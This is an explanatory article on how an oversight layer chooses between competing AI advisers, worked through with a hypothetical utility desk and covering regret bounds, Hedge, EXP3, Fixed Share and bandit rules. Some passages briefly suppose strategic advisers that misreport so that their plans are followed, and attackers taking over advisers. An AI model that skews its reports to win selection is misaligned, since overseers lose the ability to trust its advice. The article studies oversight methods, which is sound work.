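# How an oversight layer can choose between the recommendations of competing AI agents

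## What it means to choose between AI advisers

An oversight layer is the person, committee or program that decides which recommendation to carry out when several AI systems offer competing ones. It follows rules written by others, such as a regulator's limit or a company's safety policy. The AI systems are its advisers, which mathematicians also call experts, arms, base learners or forecasters. Mathematicians have studied such choices under the name "prediction with expert advice" since around 1990. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces a closely related problem, the multi-armed bandit, to work of 1933, with medical trials as the first application. The name refers to a gambler choosing among slot machines that look alike but pay out differently.

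*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides an oversight layer into the task of overseeing, the people who do it, and the organisation whose rules and processes they must follow. The overseers watch what the AI systems produce and step in when necessary, for instance to overwrite a wrong output. This description assumes human overseers, who are often too slow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and advises developers to relax approval requirements based on demonstrated performance. A program may then choose between the agents' recommendations, while people set its rules and review its results.

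### One round at an operations desk

Utilities already use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). A hypothetical utility goes further and has three AI systems, A, B and C, advise its operations desk, which must buy power for each coming hour. Each system sends the desk a plan for how much power to buy, from whom, and how much spare capacity to hold in reserve in case demand jumps or a plant fails. The regulator allows reserves to fall short in at most 2% of hours, or about 175 of the 8,760 hours in a year, and the desk cannot waive this rule.

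One round of the problem runs as follows:

1. The desk and the three systems receive the latest weather, prices and plant outages, and each system submits a plan.
2. The desk follows one plan or combines several, within the regulator's rule.
3. The hour passes. Meters and market data show what demand was, what the power cost and whether reserves fell short.
4. The desk updates its view of the three systems. The systems may also change in response to the result.

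Selection means carrying out one plan, such as B's, as it stands. Aggregation means averaging the three plans, taking a vote, or having a language model write a new plan from them. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) describes one aggregator, the election-forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, which weighted each pollster by past performance and other factors and then averaged. Averaging suits single numbers. If A, B and C propose to buy 400, 430 and 490 megawatt-hours, the mean of 440 is a sensible purchase. Averaging suits whole plans less well, since a supplier that sells only in large blocks will not deliver a third of one. Aggregation also makes it harder to tell which adviser caused a bad hour.

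The 2% rule limits how many hours in a year can have thin reserves, so it does not determine what to do in any particular hour. Slivkins classes such limits as global constraints because they apply across rounds. The desk breaches the rule only at the 176th hour with thin reserves in a year. It therefore has to manage how it uses the 175 permitted hours, which requires more than finding the adviser whose plans cost least. Those plans may cost less because they skimp on reserves.

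Many layers can also fall back on a conservative default action that is always available. For the desk, this could be a standing order to buy well above the forecast, at a high price. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds an automated layer around such a default. A program scores each action that an agent proposes and subtracts a penalty, which grows when several separate evaluators rate the action very differently from the default. A single parameter sets the penalty's weight, and if that weight is high enough, the program chooses the default.

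### Loss and regret

To keep score, the desk needs a number for how badly each plan turned out. This number is the loss, usually between 0 and 1. Suppose the desk takes a plan's avoidable cost, meaning what the plan cost beyond the cheapest plan that would have met the hour's demand, and divides it by $50,000, with anything larger counting as 1. A loss of 0.2 then stands for $10,000 of waste. The desk counts reserve shortfalls separately. Four hours might go like this:

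| Hour | Loss of A's plan | Loss of B's plan | Loss of C's plan | Plan followed | Desk's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | B | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | A | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | A | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | A | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | | 1.4 |

Regret is the layer's total loss minus the total loss of a stated comparison, usually the best single adviser in hindsight. Here that adviser is A, so the desk's regret is 1.4 − 1.1 = 0.3. *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) gives the general formula: if L is the layer's total loss and L(j) is adviser j's, regret is L − min L(j), with the minimum over all advisers. The aim is to keep regret small whatever the losses are, even if an adversary sets them. Regret can be negative, because the desk can switch between advisers and so do better than any single one. If it had followed B in hour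 2 and C in hour 4, its total loss would have been 0.9 and its regret −0.2.

Regret depends on the strategy used for comparison. *Data Dependent Regret Guarantees Against General Comparators for Full or Bandit Feedback* (2023) defines regret against any strategy from a chosen set, which may include strategies that switch advisers. Picking the best plan in each of the four hours would have lost only 0.6, so the desk's regret against that standard is 0.8. This harder standard matters when the setting is non-stationary, meaning that the advisers' relative quality changes over time. For example, System A might lead through three mild winters and fall behind in the first cold one.

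The desk is measured against its advisers rather than against a perfect plan because it knows little that they have not told it. If all three misjudge a heatwave, no rule for choosing among them will produce a good plan, so nobody can prove a useful upper bound on the desk's total loss without assuming something about the advisers. An upper bound on regret needs no such assumption, because regret measures only the part of the loss that comes from choosing badly.

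Low regret can accompany terrible results. Suppose the best of the three systems averages a loss of 0.60 over a year and the desk averages 0.61. Regret is then only 0.01 an hour, or $500, but the utility is wasting $30,500 an hour. If the best system instead averages 0.02 and the desk 0.07, regret is five times as large, but the waste is only $3,500 an hour. A utility with poor advisers therefore needs better ones, since a better selection rule will hardly reduce its losses.

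### What the desk learns, and what the advisers learn

How fast the desk can find its best adviser depends on what it sees at the end of each hour. Under full feedback, it learns how every recommendation would have turned out. Slivkins gives the example of an investor who buys one stock each morning and can look up the price of all the others in the evening. The desk is in the same position if its purchases are too small to move the market, because it can work out what all three plans would have cost once it knows demand and prices. The standard method for this case, Hedge, lowers each adviser's weight according to its losses.

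Under bandit feedback, the layer learns only how the chosen recommendation turned out. Say B's plan relies on paying factories to cut their use for an hour. If the desk follows A instead, nobody finds out how many factories would have accepted. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) studies a selector with the same limitation. It sends one of ten language models to play each round of a game and cannot observe what another model would have earned in the same position. A layer under bandit feedback has to explore, which means following an adviser it does not currently favour to learn about it. Exploration costs the desk money and may use up some of the 175 hours. Under partial feedback, the layer also learns something, but not everything, about the recommendations it passed over.

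So far we have assumed that the three systems don't change. A learning adviser does change, because its later recommendations depend on the feedback it has received. For example, the maker of C might update it every night using the hours in which the desk followed it. *Learning to Use Learners' Advice* (Singla, Hassani and Krause, 2017) studies this arrangement, using the example of a website that picks discount coupons from several marketplaces. Only the marketplace that the site selects sees how the customer responds, so only that one improves. The best adviser may learn slowly and have high losses at the start, in which case the layer stops selecting it and it stops improving.

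Ordinary regret is misleading here because C had hardly any practice during the year, so beating its recorded losses is not much of an achievement. Singla and his co-authors therefore compare the layer with what each adviser would have achieved if the layer had followed it from the first round. A related problem arises when the layer's choices affect the losses themselves, as they would if the desk bought enough power to raise prices. Slivkins gives an example with two options in which whichever one the layer neglects always looks better.

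A strategic adviser chooses its reports or its effort to make its advice more likely to be followed. For instance, if B's vendor earns a fee for every plan the desk carries out, it has a reason to make B's plans look safer than they are. Roughgarden and Schrijvers model this by separating what an adviser believes from what it reports. Their real-world example is the "wet bias" of consumer weather forecasters, who may announce a 5% chance of rain as 25% because people dislike being surprised by rain. A selection rule is incentive-compatible if an adviser does best by reporting what it believes. Whether a rule has this property depends on details such as how it computes the loss.

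### Track record and inspection

The desk can decide whose plan to follow by looking at how each system's earlier plans turned out, or by reading today's three plans and judging which is best.

Philosophers have studied the same problem with human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can justifiably trust one of two experts who contradict each other, and listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past track records. Arguments are hard to use because the novice usually cannot check the premises or how well they support the conclusion. The novice must rely instead on indirect signs, such as which expert manages to answer the other's points. Goldman accepts this as some evidence of expertise, but a quick and polished reply may come from coaching.

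Track records avoid this difficulty because specialist claims can become checkable with time. Few people can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. A novice who keeps a list of such claims and checks them can establish that somebody has expertise without acquiring it. Goldman thought this might be the best evidence a novice could have, though novices can seldom get it. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to collect the expert witnesses' past results. The desk can build track records more easily because it gets a result every hour.

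The same reasoning applies to machines. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) includes demonstrable competence among the reasons people should trust information from AI agents. The paper draws on an earlier argument by Goldman to argue that a system need not understand the truth, so long as it tracks the truth reliably.

Inspection, however, works before there is any record, and it works for decisions that nobody will repeat. It can also catch individual mistakes. A may be the best system on average and still submit a plan that relies on a power station that closed this morning. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) makes the same distinction, between choosing which model to call and choosing which output to keep. Someone who looks at the finished outputs can use differences between them that are invisible beforehand.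 But every adviser then has to produce a recommendation each time, and the layer needs a competent judge, meaning a person or model that compares the candidates before their results are known.

Competent judges are hard to find. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared a range of automated evaluators with 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas, and none did well. Language models acting as judges were especially poor at rating novelty, because they gave nearly every idea the same middling score. The prompted models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, date from 2025, so current ones may do better. Research ideas are also an unusually hard test, because the expert ratings were themselves opinions rather than measured results.

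The desk could combine the two approaches by letting a judge pick the plan each hour and recording how those picks turn out. That record is also the surest way to find out whether the judge chooses well. The literature mostly keeps the approaches separate. Mathematical work deals largely with track records, while many experiments with language models rely on a judge.

### Proofs, experiments and deployed systems

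A proof about a selection rule covers every case that meets its assumptions, including the worst possible sequence of hours, but it cannot show that a given utility meets those assumptions. Results in an ordinary year may also be far better than the worst case. Roughgarden and Schrijvers added simulations to their proofs, and the incentive-compatible rules also had substantially lower regret than the standard ones in those simulations.

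Experiments can change one thing at a time and measure the effect on real models, but their results depend on the tasks and on who does the scoring. Maryanskyy and his co-authors found a large advantage for picking one answer from a varied set. When they used judges who had not taken part in the picking, the win rates fell by 53 to 67%, although every finding kept the same direction. Results are also noisy. About five repetitions remove much of the noise from an ordinary question-and-answer benchmark, but in the games that Mammadli and colleagues used, the share of model pairs they could tell apart levelled off only at about 150 runs. Cost limited their tests of learning selectors to a single run of 300 rounds each.

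Deployed systems face real prices, real weather and advisers that change without notice. Their operators see only one history, though, and cannot rerun last winter with a different selection rule. Under full feedback, an analyst can still calculate what another rule would have cost, provided the choices did not affect the results. That takes good records, which many operators lack. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did or why.

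## What can be proved when advisers are fixed

The oldest proofs about selection concern advisers that do not react to the layer's choices. Their advice may be good one hour and poor the next, but it would be the same whichever plan the desk followed. The proofs also assume full feedback.

### From majority votes to Hedge

Suppose one adviser is never wrong and all of them answer only yes-or-no questions, such as whether demand will pass 500 megawatt-hours in the next hour. The layer can follow the majority and drop every adviser that makes a mistake. Whenever the majority is wrong, the layer drops at least half of the remaining advisers. With N advisers, it therefore makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or 9 for 1,000 advisers. This method, called the Halving Algorithm, fails when no adviser is perfect, because the layer eventually drops all of them.

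*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) reduces an adviser's influence after each mistake instead of dismissing the adviser. Every adviser starts with a weight of 1, and the layer gives the answer whose supporters have the larger total weight. It then multiplies the weight of each adviser that was wrong by a fixed factor β, such as 0.9.

The proof compares two quantities. When the layer is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer, so the total shrinks to at most (1 + β)/2 of what it was, or 95% if β is 0.9. After M mistakes by the layer, the total is at most N × 0.95^M. An adviser that has made m mistakes still has a weight of 0.9^m, which cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms gives

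M ≤ (ln N + m ln(1/β)) / ln(2/(1 + β)).

If the best of three advisers makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 hours, the layer makes at most 226. No choice of β brings the multiplier on m below 2. Littlestone and Warmuth removed this factor of 2 by letting the layer follow one adviser at random, with probability proportional to its weight. This changes the denominator to 1 − β, and the expected number of mistakes in the same example is at most 116.

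Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, extended the method from right-or-wrong answers to any loss between 0 and 1. They introduced it with a gambler who divides each race's stake among friends according to how well they have been doing, and named the algorithm Hedge. For the desk it works as follows:

1. Give every adviser a weight of 1.
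2. Divide each weight by the total weight. Treat the results as probabilities, draw one adviser and follow its plan.
3. When the hour is over, work out every adviser's loss, including those the desk did not follow.
4. Multiply each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss) and return to step 2.

The number η is the learning rate, and a higher rate moves probability faster towards whichever adviser is ahead. After any number of rounds, an adviser's weight is e^(−η × its total loss), so the order of the losses makes no difference.

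Here is Hedge with η = 1 on the four hours from the earlier loss table:

| Hour | Losses of A, B, C | Chance of following A | Chance of following B | Chance of following C | Desk's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.367 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 39.1% | 28.9% | 32.0% | 0.338 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 39.8% | 36.0% | 24.2% | 0.296 |
| 4 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 43.7% | 32.4% | 24.0% | 0.296 |
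| Total | 1.1, 1.3, 1.4 | | | | 1.297 |

After hour 1 the weights are e^(−0.2) = 0.819 for A, 0.607 for B and 0.670 for C. Dividing each by their total, 2.096, gives the chances for hour 2. B does best of the three in hour 2, and its weight overtakes C's. The desk's expected regret over the four hours is 1.297 − 1.1, or about 0.2.

### Why regret stays small

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006) gives the modern proof, which also tracks the total weight W. W is a potential function, a single number that summarises the current state. It starts at N, and the proof bounds its final value from above and below.

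If the best adviser's total loss is L*, its final weight is e^(−ηL*), which is a lower bound on W.

The upper bound starts from a single round, in which W is multiplied by the average of e^(−η × loss) over the advisers, weighted by the desk's probabilities. Hoeffding's lemma limits the average of an exponential when the exponent has a limited range, and *Online mirror descent and dual averaging* (2020) also uses it for this step. For losses between 0 and 1, this average is at most e^(−η × the desk's expected loss + η²/8), so a large expected loss forces W to shrink. Multiplying these bounds over T rounds gives a final W of at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8), where L is the desk's total expected loss.

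The lower bound cannot exceed the upper one, so e^(−ηL*) ≤ N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term comes from starting without knowing which adviser is best, and it falls as η rises. The second comes from overreacting to individual rounds, and it grows with η. The bound is smallest when the two terms are equal, at η = √(8 ln N / T), where it becomes √(T ln N / 2).

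### The bound in numbers

For three advisers and 1,000 rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.094, which makes each of the bound's two terms 11.7 and their sum 23.4. At $50,000 per unit of loss, the desk can expect to waste at most $1.17 million more than the best of its three systems would over 1,000 hours, or $1,170 an hour. Over a full year, the bound rises to 69, but the hourly figure falls to about $400 because total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

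With 1,000 advisers instead of three, the 1,000-round bound is 59. That is only 2.5 times as large, for more than 300 times as many advisers, because N enters through its logarithm. Adding near-duplicates raises the bound even less. If 100 of the 1,000 advisers tie for best, their combined weight gives the lower bound on W, and ln N becomes ln(1,000/100). With η adjusted to match, the bound falls to 34.

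The desk has a tighter bound if one of its advisers is good. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a bound of √(2L* ln N) + ln N for a layer that knows L* in advance. If the best of the three systems loses 20 over 1,000 hours, this bound is 7.7, compared with 23.4 for the general bound. If the best system loses 600, this bound is 37, so the general bound is better. A layer that does not know L* can adjust η as it goes, which roughly doubles the leading term.

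The formula for η also uses T, and a utility seldom knows how many hours it will go on using the same three systems. It can restart Hedge periodically, doubling the length of each period, which multiplies the bound by about 3.4, to 80. Lowering η gradually gives a smaller bound. *Online mirror descent and dual averaging* proves a bound of √(T ln N) when η is inversely proportional to the square root of the round number, so not knowing T raises the desk's bound from 23.4 to 33.

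### Picking needs chance, averaging does not

A layer that carries out one plan unchanged has to choose it partly at random. Suppose the desk always followed the system with the lowest total loss so far. An adversary who knew this rule and the past results could predict the desk's choice each hour and give that plan a loss of 1 and the others 0. After 1,000 hours the desk would have lost 1,000. The three systems' losses would also total 1,000, because exactly one of them lost 1 each hour, so the best would have lost at most 333. Regret would be at least 667. The same attack works on every rule that uses no randomness.

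Hedge's guarantee holds even if the adversary knows the probabilities, as long as it doesn't know the draw. In *Introduction to Online Optimization* (Bubeck, 2011), the layer and the adversary choose at the same time, so the adversary can't see the draw first. A utility would have to make sure that power sellers can't find out which plan the desk has drawn before they set their prices. Otherwise, the guarantee no longer holds.

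Randomising also means that the bound applies to the desk's expected loss, so its actual loss may exceed the bound. Littlestone and Warmuth limit the probability that it does so by a large margin, provided the draws are independent of each other and of the outcomes. In the example with at most 116 expected mistakes, the probability of more than 151 mistakes is at most about 3%.

Averaging needs no random draw if the loss is convex, which means that the average of several forecasts never loses more than the forecasts lose on average. Suppose demand is 450 megawatt-hours and the proposals are the earlier ones to buy 400, 430 and 490. They miss by 50, 20 and 40, so a system picked at random misses by 37 on average, while the mean of 440 misses by only 10. The errors partly cancel because they lie on both sides of the truth. If demand were 520, all three proposals would be too low, and the mean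 would miss by 80, the same as the average of the three errors. A layer that averages the forecasts using Hedge's weights therefore has the same regret bound as one that picks a forecast at random, and its bound does not depend on the outcome of a draw.

For some losses the advantage is much larger. Suppose the desk scores forecasts by their squared error, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. Squared error is "exp-concave", which means that for a small enough η, e^(−η × loss) is a concave function of the forecast. The averaged forecast's loss is then low enough that the η²/8 term drops out of the proof, leaving a bound of (ln N)/η. Since η can be as high as ½, regret is at most 2 ln N, or 2.2 for three advisers, however many rounds there are. Kivinen and Warmuth (1999), in *Averaging Expert Predictions*, report an even lower bound of ½ ln N, or 0.55, for a method due to Vovk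 that combines forecasts in a more complicated way than a weighted mean. They also note that absolute error allows only weaker bounds.

None of this helps when the advisers recommend whole plans that can't be sensibly averaged. The desk then has to pick one plan, and the √(T ln N / 2) bound applies.

### No rule can do much better

Coin tosses show why regret has to grow with √T. Suppose a separate fair coin decides whether each adviser's loss in each round is 0 or 1. Past results then don't help to predict future losses, so every rule has an expected loss of 500 over 1,000 rounds. But the luckiest of three advisers will on average lose about 13.4 less, so any rule must have a regret of at least about 13.4 on some sequence of losses. For 1,000 advisers the same calculation gives about 51, while Hedge's bound is 59. The ratio of the two figures approaches 1 as the number of advisers and rounds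 grows, so no rule can improve on √(T ln N / 2) by a constant factor in general.

Hedge leaves more room for improvement when there are few advisers, and mathematicians now know exactly how much for up to five. With many rounds, the lowest regret that any rule can guarantee is about 0.399√T for two advisers, 0.532√T for three and 0.627√T for four. *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) added the value for five, 0.692√T. Over 1,000 rounds, the best possible guarantee is about 16.8 for three advisers, compared with 23.4 for Hedge, and 21.9 for five, compared with 28.4. The adversary that forces this much regret ranks the advisers by their results so far. With five advisers, it tosses a coin each round to decide whether the first and third do well or the other three do. Gravin, Peres and Sivan had conjectured that splitting the ranks into odd and even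 was the best attack for any number of advisers, but this is true only for up to four. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) proved that no fixed split of the ranks is always best for six or more advisers, and the optimal attack there is still unknown. ChatGPT and Claude helped to develop the proofs in both papers, and Calder and Drenska formalised the main results in the proof-checking language Lean.

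### Seeing only the chosen result

Under bandit feedback, the desk cannot carry out step 3 of Hedge. The standard remedy is the EXP3 algorithm, which runs Hedge on estimated losses. The adviser that the layer followed gets an estimate equal to its actual loss divided by the probability with which the layer chose it, and every other adviser gets an estimate of 0. In hour 1 of the example, the desk follows B with probability 1/3 and loses 0.5, so B's estimate is 1.5. If the desk had followed another system, B's estimate would have been 0. Averaged over the desk's random choice, B's estimate is 1/3 × 1.5 = 0.5, which is its true loss. Without this division, called importance weighting, an adviser would build up losses merely by being chosen often.

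The estimates are right on average but noisy. With η = 1, B's single mediocre hour would cut its chance of being followed from 33% to 10%, while under Hedge it fell only to 29%. Estimates can become extreme when the desk is unlikely to follow an adviser. If the desk follows an adviser with a probability of 1% and that adviser loses 0.5, the estimated loss is 50. EXP3 therefore needs a lower learning rate.

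The potential-function proof still works with estimates in place of losses, but the estimates can exceed 1, so the earlier form of Hoeffding's lemma no longer applies. A cruder inequality replaces the η²/8 term with η²/2 times the average squared estimate, weighted by the layer's probabilities. If the layer follows an adviser with probability p and that adviser's loss is ℓ, the squared estimate is ℓ²/p² with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is ℓ²/p. Weighting by p gives ℓ², which is at most 1. The sum over all N advisers is therefore at most N, and the regret bound becomes (ln N)/η + ηTN/2, which equals √(2TN ln N) with the best choice of η.

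For three advisers and 1,000 rounds, this comes to 81. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire established EXP3 in a 2002 paper. In their version, the layer also picks uniformly at random in a small share of rounds, and their looser analysis gives a bound of about 150. Both bounds are several times the 23.4 guaranteed under full feedback. To bring the guaranteed average regret down to 0.05, or $2,500 an hour, the desk needs about 220 hours under full feedback and about 2,640 hours, 12 times as long, under bandit feedback, using the tighter EXP3 bound.

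The gap widens with the number of advisers, because N now appears outside the logarithm. With 1,000 advisers and 1,000 rounds, the EXP3 bound is about 3,700, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1,000. The desk could follow each adviser only once. A better algorithm would not help much, since Auer and his co-authors also showed that the regret of any rule under bandit feedback must grow at least in proportion to √(TN). A layer with many advisers therefore gains a great deal if it can work out afterwards how the plans it rejected would have performed.

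### What the guarantee covers and what it assumes

These bounds hold for any sequence of advice and results, even one chosen by an attacker. The advisers need not be independent or honest, and their past results need not predict their future ones. If an attacker takes over B and C while A still loses 20 over 1,000 hours, Hedge's expected loss over those hours is at most 43.4, whatever plans the attacker submits. The bounds still compare Hedge with the best single adviser over the whole period. If the best adviser changes during that period, the oversight layer needs a variant of Hedge called Fixed Share.

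The guarantee depends on the limit set on losses. The desk counts any waste above $50,000 as a loss of 1, so an attacker's plan that causes a $5 million blackout counts the same as one that wastes $50,000. The desk could raise the limit to $5 million, but every guarantee in dollars would then be 100 times weaker, and the $1.17 million for 1,000 hours would become $117 million. Hedge will also sometimes follow a bad adviser before that adviser's weight has fallen. It therefore suits decisions in which a single mistake is tolerable, and an oversight layer that faces possible catastrophes needs other protection against them.

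Freund and Schapire's proof holds even if losses depend on past choices, and even if an adversary sets each round's losses after seeing the layer's current probabilities. But it always compares the layer's losses with those the advisers actually recorded. People usually take the guarantee to mean that the desk does nearly as well as if it had followed the best adviser all along, which assumes that losses do not depend on past choices. If the desk's earlier purchases have pushed up prices, or if C would have improved with practice, the desk can no longer tell from those records what would have happened if it had followed A or C from the start.

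## What can be proved when the best adviser changes

A vendor can replace the model behind an AI system overnight, and a system that was best in mild weather may be the worst in a cold snap. Hurricane forecasters work with models that change each season. Hedge's guarantee still holds under such changes, but it is of little use if even the best single adviser was bad for much of the period.

### One swap

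Suppose the desk has only two systems, A and B. For the first 500 hours, every plan from A has a loss of 0 and every plan from B has a loss of 1. Then a faulty update ruins A and a good one repairs B, so the losses are reversed for the next 500 hours. The desk runs Hedge with a learning rate η of 0.1.

After 500 hours, A's weight is 1 and B's is e^(−50), or about 2 × 10^(−22). After that, A's weight shrinks by about 10% an hour while B's stays the same, so B's weight takes another 500 hours to equal A's. A higher learning rate would not speed this up, because Hedge's weights depend only on total losses, and the totals don't become equal until hour 1,000.

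The desk's expected loss is 500.5, or about $25 million, nearly all of it after the swap. Its regret is 0.5, because A and B each lost 500. A layer that switched from A to B at the right moment would have lost nothing.

Switching regret measures this failure by comparing the layer with the best sequence of advisers that changes at most k times. It equals ordinary regret when k = 0. In this example, Hedge's switching regret with k = 1 is 500.5.

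### Fixed Share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved the problem by adding one step to Hedge. After each round's loss update, every adviser gives up a small share α of its weight, which the other advisers divide equally. If v(i) is adviser i's weight after the loss update, scaled so that all the weights add up to 1, its weight for the next round is

(1 − α) × v(i) + α × (1 − v(i)) / (N − 1).

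This method is called Fixed Share. An adviser that has done badly for a long time keeps a small weight, so it can recover quickly. With a share of 0.01, the loss update cuts B's weight by about a tenth each hour, and B receives about 1% of A's weight. B's chance of being followed settles at 9.5% and passes 50% within 18 hours of the swap.

| Rule (η = 0.1) | Hours for B to catch up | Expected loss before the swap | Expected loss after the swap | Total |
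|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 500 | 7.2 | 493.3 | 500.5 |
| Fixed Share, α = 0.01 | 18 | 52.8 | 64.0 | 116.8 |
| Fixed Share, α = 0.001 | 40 | 12.2 | 44.8 | 56.9 |

This readiness adds to the desk's losses in ordinary hours. With α = 0.01, the constant 9.5% chance of following the wrong system accounts for about 95 of the 117 lost. Lowering α to 0.001 slows recovery but halves the total loss, because there is only one swap in 1,000 hours.

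Robinson and Herbster's *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* uses a common variant in which each adviser shares with all N advisers, including itself. B then needs 24 hours instead of 18, but the regret bound is essentially the same.

### What each switch costs

The proof for Hedge compared the total weight with the weight of the best adviser. For Fixed Share, one can follow the weight along the comparison sequence instead. In a round without a switch, the current adviser keeps at least 1 − α of its weight. At a switch, the next adviser receives at least α/N of the old one's weight. Sharing leaves the total weight unchanged, so the upper bound from Hedge's proof still applies. The result, which Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove in a more general form, is that switching regret is at most

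(ln N)/η + ηT/8 + (k/η) ln(N/α) + ((T − 1 − k)/η) ln(1/(1 − α)).

The first two terms are Hedge's bound. Each switch adds ln(N/α)/η, which is large when the share is small. The last term is the cost of sharing in all the rounds without a switch. The best share is k/(T − 1), the fraction of rounds at which a switch occurs. With the best α and η, the desk's three systems and 1,000 hours give these bounds:

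| Switches | Bound on switching regret | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | $1,170 |
| 1 | 71 | $3,600 |
| 5 | 138 | $6,900 |
| 10 | 184 | $9,200 |
| 50 | 357 | $17,800 |

The bound grows with k because the layer is compared with more sequences. One could treat each sequence as an adviser and run Hedge on all of them. With three systems and exactly five switches in 1,000 hours, there are about 8 × 10^14 sequences, and Hedge's bound for that many advisers is 131. Fixed Share has almost the same bound, 138, and stores only three weights.

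Some of this growth is unavoidable. When coin tosses decide every loss, as in the lower bound for a fixed adviser, the luckiest of three systems beats the layer by about 4.2 on average over a block of 100 hours. The 1,000 hours contain ten such blocks, so a sequence that picks the luckiest system in each block beats the layer by about 42 on average, with at most nine switches. The luckiest single system over the whole period beats it by 13.4 on average.

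As before, averaging numerical forecasts leads to less loss than picking one. For squared error, Robinson and Herbster give a bound of about 19 for three advisers and five switches, if the layer combines the forecasts by Vovk's method. They also improve on Fixed Share when the same few advisers keep returning to the top, as a winter model and a summer model might, by directing some of the shared weight to advisers that did well in the past. With 500,000 advisers, 4,000 rounds and 40 switches back and forth between the same two, their bound is about 38% below Fixed Share's. The improvement is far smaller with three advisers, because finding the right one again is easy.

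An operator may prefer a guarantee that covers every week to one that depends on the number of switches. Adaptive regret is the layer's largest regret over any stretch of rounds up to a given length. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that Fixed Share also bounds adaptive regret. If the desk tunes Fixed Share for stretches of up to 168 hours, its loss in any week exceeds that of the week's best system by at most 24.6, or about $1.2 million.

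### Forgetting old results

A layer can also adapt by giving less weight to old results. Discounting multiplies every past loss by a factor γ, slightly below 1, after each round. With γ = 0.99, a loss from 100 rounds ago counts for 37% of its original value. A sliding window counts the last τ rounds in full and ignores everything earlier. In the swap example, B catches up after 69 hours if Hedge discounts with γ = 0.99, and after 50 hours if it uses a 100-hour window.

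Forgetting matters more under bandit feedback, where the layer gets no new evidence about an adviser it has stopped following. Many bandit rules belong to the upper confidence bound (UCB) family. These rules score each adviser by its average reward (here, 1 minus the loss) plus a bonus that shrinks as the layer tries that adviser more often. The layer follows the adviser with the highest score, so it may choose one because it looks good or because little is known about it.

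Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed UCB with discounting and with a sliding window. They show that, for k changes in the advisers' quality, the windowed version follows any given inferior adviser at most about

C × (T log τ)/τ + k × τ

times, where C grows as the gap in quality shrinks. The first term is the cost of forgetting too fast. The layer keeps discarding what it knows about weak advisers and has to try them again. The second is the cost of forgetting too slowly, since results from before a change can mislead the layer for up to τ rounds. A good window is proportional to √(T log T / k). For 1,000 rounds, their formula gives a window of about 166 rounds for one change and 53 for ten.

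Their simulation shows why ordinary UCB is unreliable here. The third of three options was mediocre for 3,000 rounds, then the best until round 5,000, then mediocre again. Ordinary UCB detected the improvement quickly because it had tried the third option so rarely that the option's bonus was still large. But after round 5,000 it took a very long time to return to the first option. The discounted and windowed versions adapted much faster. Researchers have since tested both versions for choosing between language models.

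Garivier and Moulines also prove that any rule with low regret in a stable world has this weakness. If a rule rarely tries inferior advisers, then for some sequence of changes it will take a long time to detect that one has improved. If its regret without changes is R, its regret with changes can be at least proportional to T/R. Ordinary UCB's regret without changes grows only with log T, so its regret with changes can be on the order of T/log T, nearly proportional to the number of rounds. Every rule must therefore have regret of at least order √T in one of the two cases.

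### How one change can defeat a bandit rule

*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) studies how past observations slow a rule's response to change. If an adviser earned nothing in its first 50 trials and then becomes perfect, its average reward reaches 0.5 only after 50 more trials. A layer that chooses by average reward may take very long to give it those trials. One common rule, ε-greedy, follows the adviser with the best average but picks at random in a fraction ε of rounds. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that a single change can make this rule lose at least T/8 in reward over T rounds, whatever ε is. Frequent random picks speed up recovery, but they also lose reward.

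They also show that no window length makes sliding-window UCB optimal. A short window holds too few results to distinguish two advisers of nearly equal quality, while a long one can keep the wrong adviser ranked first after a change. Whatever the window length, one of these problems can force regret of order T^(2/3), even with at most one change. Garivier and Moulines' lower regret figures don't contradict this, because they apply when the gap in quality stays fixed as T grows.

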